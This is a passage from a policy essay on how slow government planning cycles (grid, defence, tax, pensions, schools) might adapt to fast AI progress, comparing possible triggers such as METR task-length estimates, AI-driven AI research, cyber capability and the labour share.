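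Tests on real work give much lower results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. The extrapolation implied that in September AI could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. By Naam's ratios, the companies' data implied about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Critics replied that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both. Those objections could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the extrapolated figure is more than 100 times the companies' figures.

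A planner can conclude that AI's abilities on well-defined tasks change much faster than any official planning cycle, and that its effect on ordinary work changes more slowly, though nobody has measured that pace well.

### Which commitments can wait?

A slow cycle does little harm if a government can easily reverse its decisions. It matters most for commitments that are hard to reverse and also exposed, meaning that transformative AI would greatly change their cost or value. The ratings in this table are rough judgements for a country like Britain.

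| Commitment | Exposure | How hard to reverse | Needed now | Can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | High | Very hard | Routes, land and permissions | Lines that serve only data centres |
| Defence equipment | High | Very hard | Designs with replaceable software | Later batches |
| Tax base | Very high | Rates easy, new taxes slow | Drafting and collection systems | Bringing new taxes into force |
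| Pensions | Medium | Hard for people near retirement | A rule for falling wages | Pension age for the young |
| School places | Low | Moderately hard | Very little | Most building decisions |

Grid planners have to act before they know how much power AI will need. In 2023 Nick Winser, then Britain's electricity networks commissioner, found that a major transmission line could take 14 years to plan and build, and thought seven was achievable. Even at seven years, a government that waits until 2030 to see how much AI needs will get its new lines in 2037. The risk of building too much is tolerable because electric cars and heating will also need power. A line to a remote site that has only data centres is riskier, and its builders could reasonably ask the AI companies to share the cost.

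Defence equipment has similar lead times but is more likely to become obsolete. Britain's Dreadnought submarines are expected to enter service in the early 2030s and last at least 30 years. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government has promised to raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2035. It will therefore sign many long contracts during the decade in which AI may change warfare most. It can't postpone them all, but it can order equipment in smaller batches and insist on the right to replace software and sensors without the manufacturer's permission.

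The tax base is the most exposed. Income tax and National Insurance, a payroll tax, raise 18½ per cent of GDP, or about 45 per cent of British revenue. A chancellor can change their rates in a single budget, but raising them is little help if wages are disappearing. A new tax takes much longer. Drivers will start paying the per-mile charge on electric cars in April 2028, almost two and a half years after the government announced it. A tax on computing power or on AI companies' profits would probably take longer, since officials would have to define what they were taxing, which they could do now at little cost.

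State pensions are less exposed to AI than they look, since the number of pensioners doesn't depend on it, although the taxes that pay for them do. Under the "triple lock", the pension rises each year by whichever is highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent. If AI pushed average earnings down by 2 per cent a year for five years and inflation stayed below 2.5 per cent, the pension would gain 25 per cent relative to wages, or (1.025 ÷ 0.98)^5. Ministers can change the rule quickly, as they did in 2021, when they dropped the earnings link for a year because the pandemic had distorted the figures. But a rule for falling wages is worth adding early, because it would be easier to agree on before any group had started to gain from its absence.

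Most decisions about school buildings can wait. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects education spending to fall from 4.3 to 3.4 per cent of GDP over its projection as children become a smaller share of the population, so the country needs few new school places. Families will also want schools even if AI does most of the teaching. The curriculum is more exposed to changes in AI, because a child who starts school at five in 2026 will leave at 18 in 2039, but ministers can revise it several times before then.

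### Triggers for AI

Governments can hold back the parts that can wait until a trigger tells them to go ahead. A trigger is useful if it leaves enough time:

warning > delay in the data + time to decide + time to carry out the decision

Here "warning" is the time between the change that the trigger measures and the harm that the government wants to prevent. Four candidates compare as follows:

| Trigger | Warning | Delay in the data | Who can act |
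|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Possibly years | Weeks to months | Nobody has a duty to |
| AI's share of AI research | Possibly the longest | Depends on the companies | Mainly the companies |
| Cyber capability | Very short | Days to weeks, with access | Ministers and security agencies |
| Labour share | None | About three months, then revisions | Treasury and parliament |

Task length is an attractive measure because it will probably change well before employment does. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, which is very fast compared with official statistics, but it skips some models and publishes results for others late. The larger problem is that its estimates are imprecise. Suppose a government had decided in January 2026 to act when AI could do 24-hour tasks, which Cotra then expected by the end of the year. In February the best estimate was 12 hours, but the range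 was 5.3 to 66, so officials could not have told whether AI had reached the threshold. METR also has no authority over any government, so ministers would have to promise in advance to respond to its figures.

Tracking how much AI research is done by AI could give even earlier warning, since research speeds up before models become more capable. Anthropic's safety policy already includes such a trigger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate was that progress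 had doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. A few days later the company agreed in an amended securities filing, though it based this on what it expected from future models. Whether such a trigger fires can depend on its exact wording. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used METR's estimates to put AI's own contribution at 1.7 times, so a trigger that counted only that contribution would not have fired.

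A government could not have checked either version from public documents, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up its competitors. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave a finance ministry with a conclusion it can't audit. OpenAI publishes more. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers its researchers' use of AI agents, what the agents cost relative to human labour, and the number of experiments. A September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives March 2028 as the company's goal for an automated AI researcher, about four months before Britain's next long-term fiscal projections are due. Governments that want to use this trigger will probably have to require companies to report the figures in confidence to a public body that can test them.

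Cyber capability is easier to act on. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is part of the government, tests models' ability to break into computer networks, often before release. Ministers and security agencies can respond by repairing public systems without a new law. But the warning is very short, since a criminal could use a dangerous model on the day it becomes available. A jump in hacking ability is also a poor guide to wages or pensions, so this trigger is of little use outside network defence.

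The labour share, by contrast, measures something the Treasury cares about and can respond to, but it falls only once the harm has begun. Britain's statistics office publishes the accounts needed to calculate it about three months after each quarter ends, and often revises them later.

Suppose wages fall by 5 percentage points a year as a share of GDP, and the trigger is a 3-point drop that lasts another two quarters. The share crosses the threshold after about seven months. Confirming the drop takes six more months and waiting for the data takes three, so the delay reaches 16 months, by which time the share has fallen by almost 7 points. If a new tax then takes as long as the electric car charge did, the share will be down by about 19 points when the first money arrives. At the Office for Budget Responsibility's tax rates, the government would by then be losing revenue worth about 3.7 per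 cent of GDP a year, nearly the whole loss in the office's 50-year scenario.

Payroll records would be quicker. The British tax authority receives them whenever employers pay their staff, and the first monthly figures on employee numbers and pay appear within weeks. The records can also show trouble in one industry or among young workers before it affects the national total.

Governments might fill the gap between benchmarks and wages by testing AI on their own work. Every three months, a ministry could give the latest AI systems a sample of real casework and have experienced staff grade the results alongside human work, without knowing which was which. If AI met the standard in half of the ministry's occupations, that would be strong evidence that private offices could soon automate similar jobs. Hong's results suggest that AI would not yet have reached this trigger point. Companies would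 find the test harder to influence than a published benchmark, and the civil servants who ran it would already work for the ministers who had to respond.

### Would faster revision make policy unstable?

Long planning cycles exist partly because people rely on plans. A farmer who knows what EU subsidies will be for the next seven years can borrow to buy land, and a worker can save sensibly only if the pension rules stay roughly the same. Companies that expect a government to change its energy plan every year will demand higher returns before they build. Von der Leyen thinks a budget that is 90 per cent allocated is too inflexible, but the regions that receive the money may regard those allocations as a promise.

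Frequent revision can also mean reacting to noise. In August 2026, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave a 50 per cent chance that AI systems would surpass the best human researchers before 2029. By November, the group's forecasters all expected this to happen in 2027. They may be right, but a ministry can't redesign its pension system every time a small group of forecasters updates its model. Staff who are always writing the next plan would also have less time to carry out the current one.

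These are serious objections to changing commitments often, but weaker objections to checking assumptions often. The Bank of England normally reviews interest rates eight times a year while its inflation target stays at 2 per cent, and few people regard this as unstable. Similarly, the Office for Budget Responsibility could publish a short update on AI every year, revising its figures for productivity and the wage share without needing to change those for population, and keep the full 50-year projection on its two-year cycle.

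More frequent checks don't have to produce more false alarms. Suppose each check has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting that a threshold has been crossed. A government that checks once a year has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm that year. If it checks every month and acts on any single result, the chance rises to 72 per cent (1 − 0.9^12). If it acts only after two such results in a row, the chance falls back to about 10 per cent, and it can still respond within two months of a real change. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a flawed test would give the same wrong answer every month. The government would therefore do better to require agreement between two different measures, such as payroll data and tests on its own casework.

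Announcing the trigger in advance can also make policy more predictable. If a company knows that a tax on computing power will begin when the wage share falls below a stated level, it can plan for that. Without the announcement, it has to guess what the government would do in a crisis.

This works only if people believe that ministers will let the trigger operate. British budgets were normally based on fuel duty rising with inflation, but chancellors cancelled the increase every year from 2011 to 2024 because drivers disliked it. A tax that starts automatically would face similar pressure, probably from companies with far more money than drivers. Parliament could make cancellation harder by requiring a vote and a published estimate of the lost revenue, though a majority could still repeal the law.
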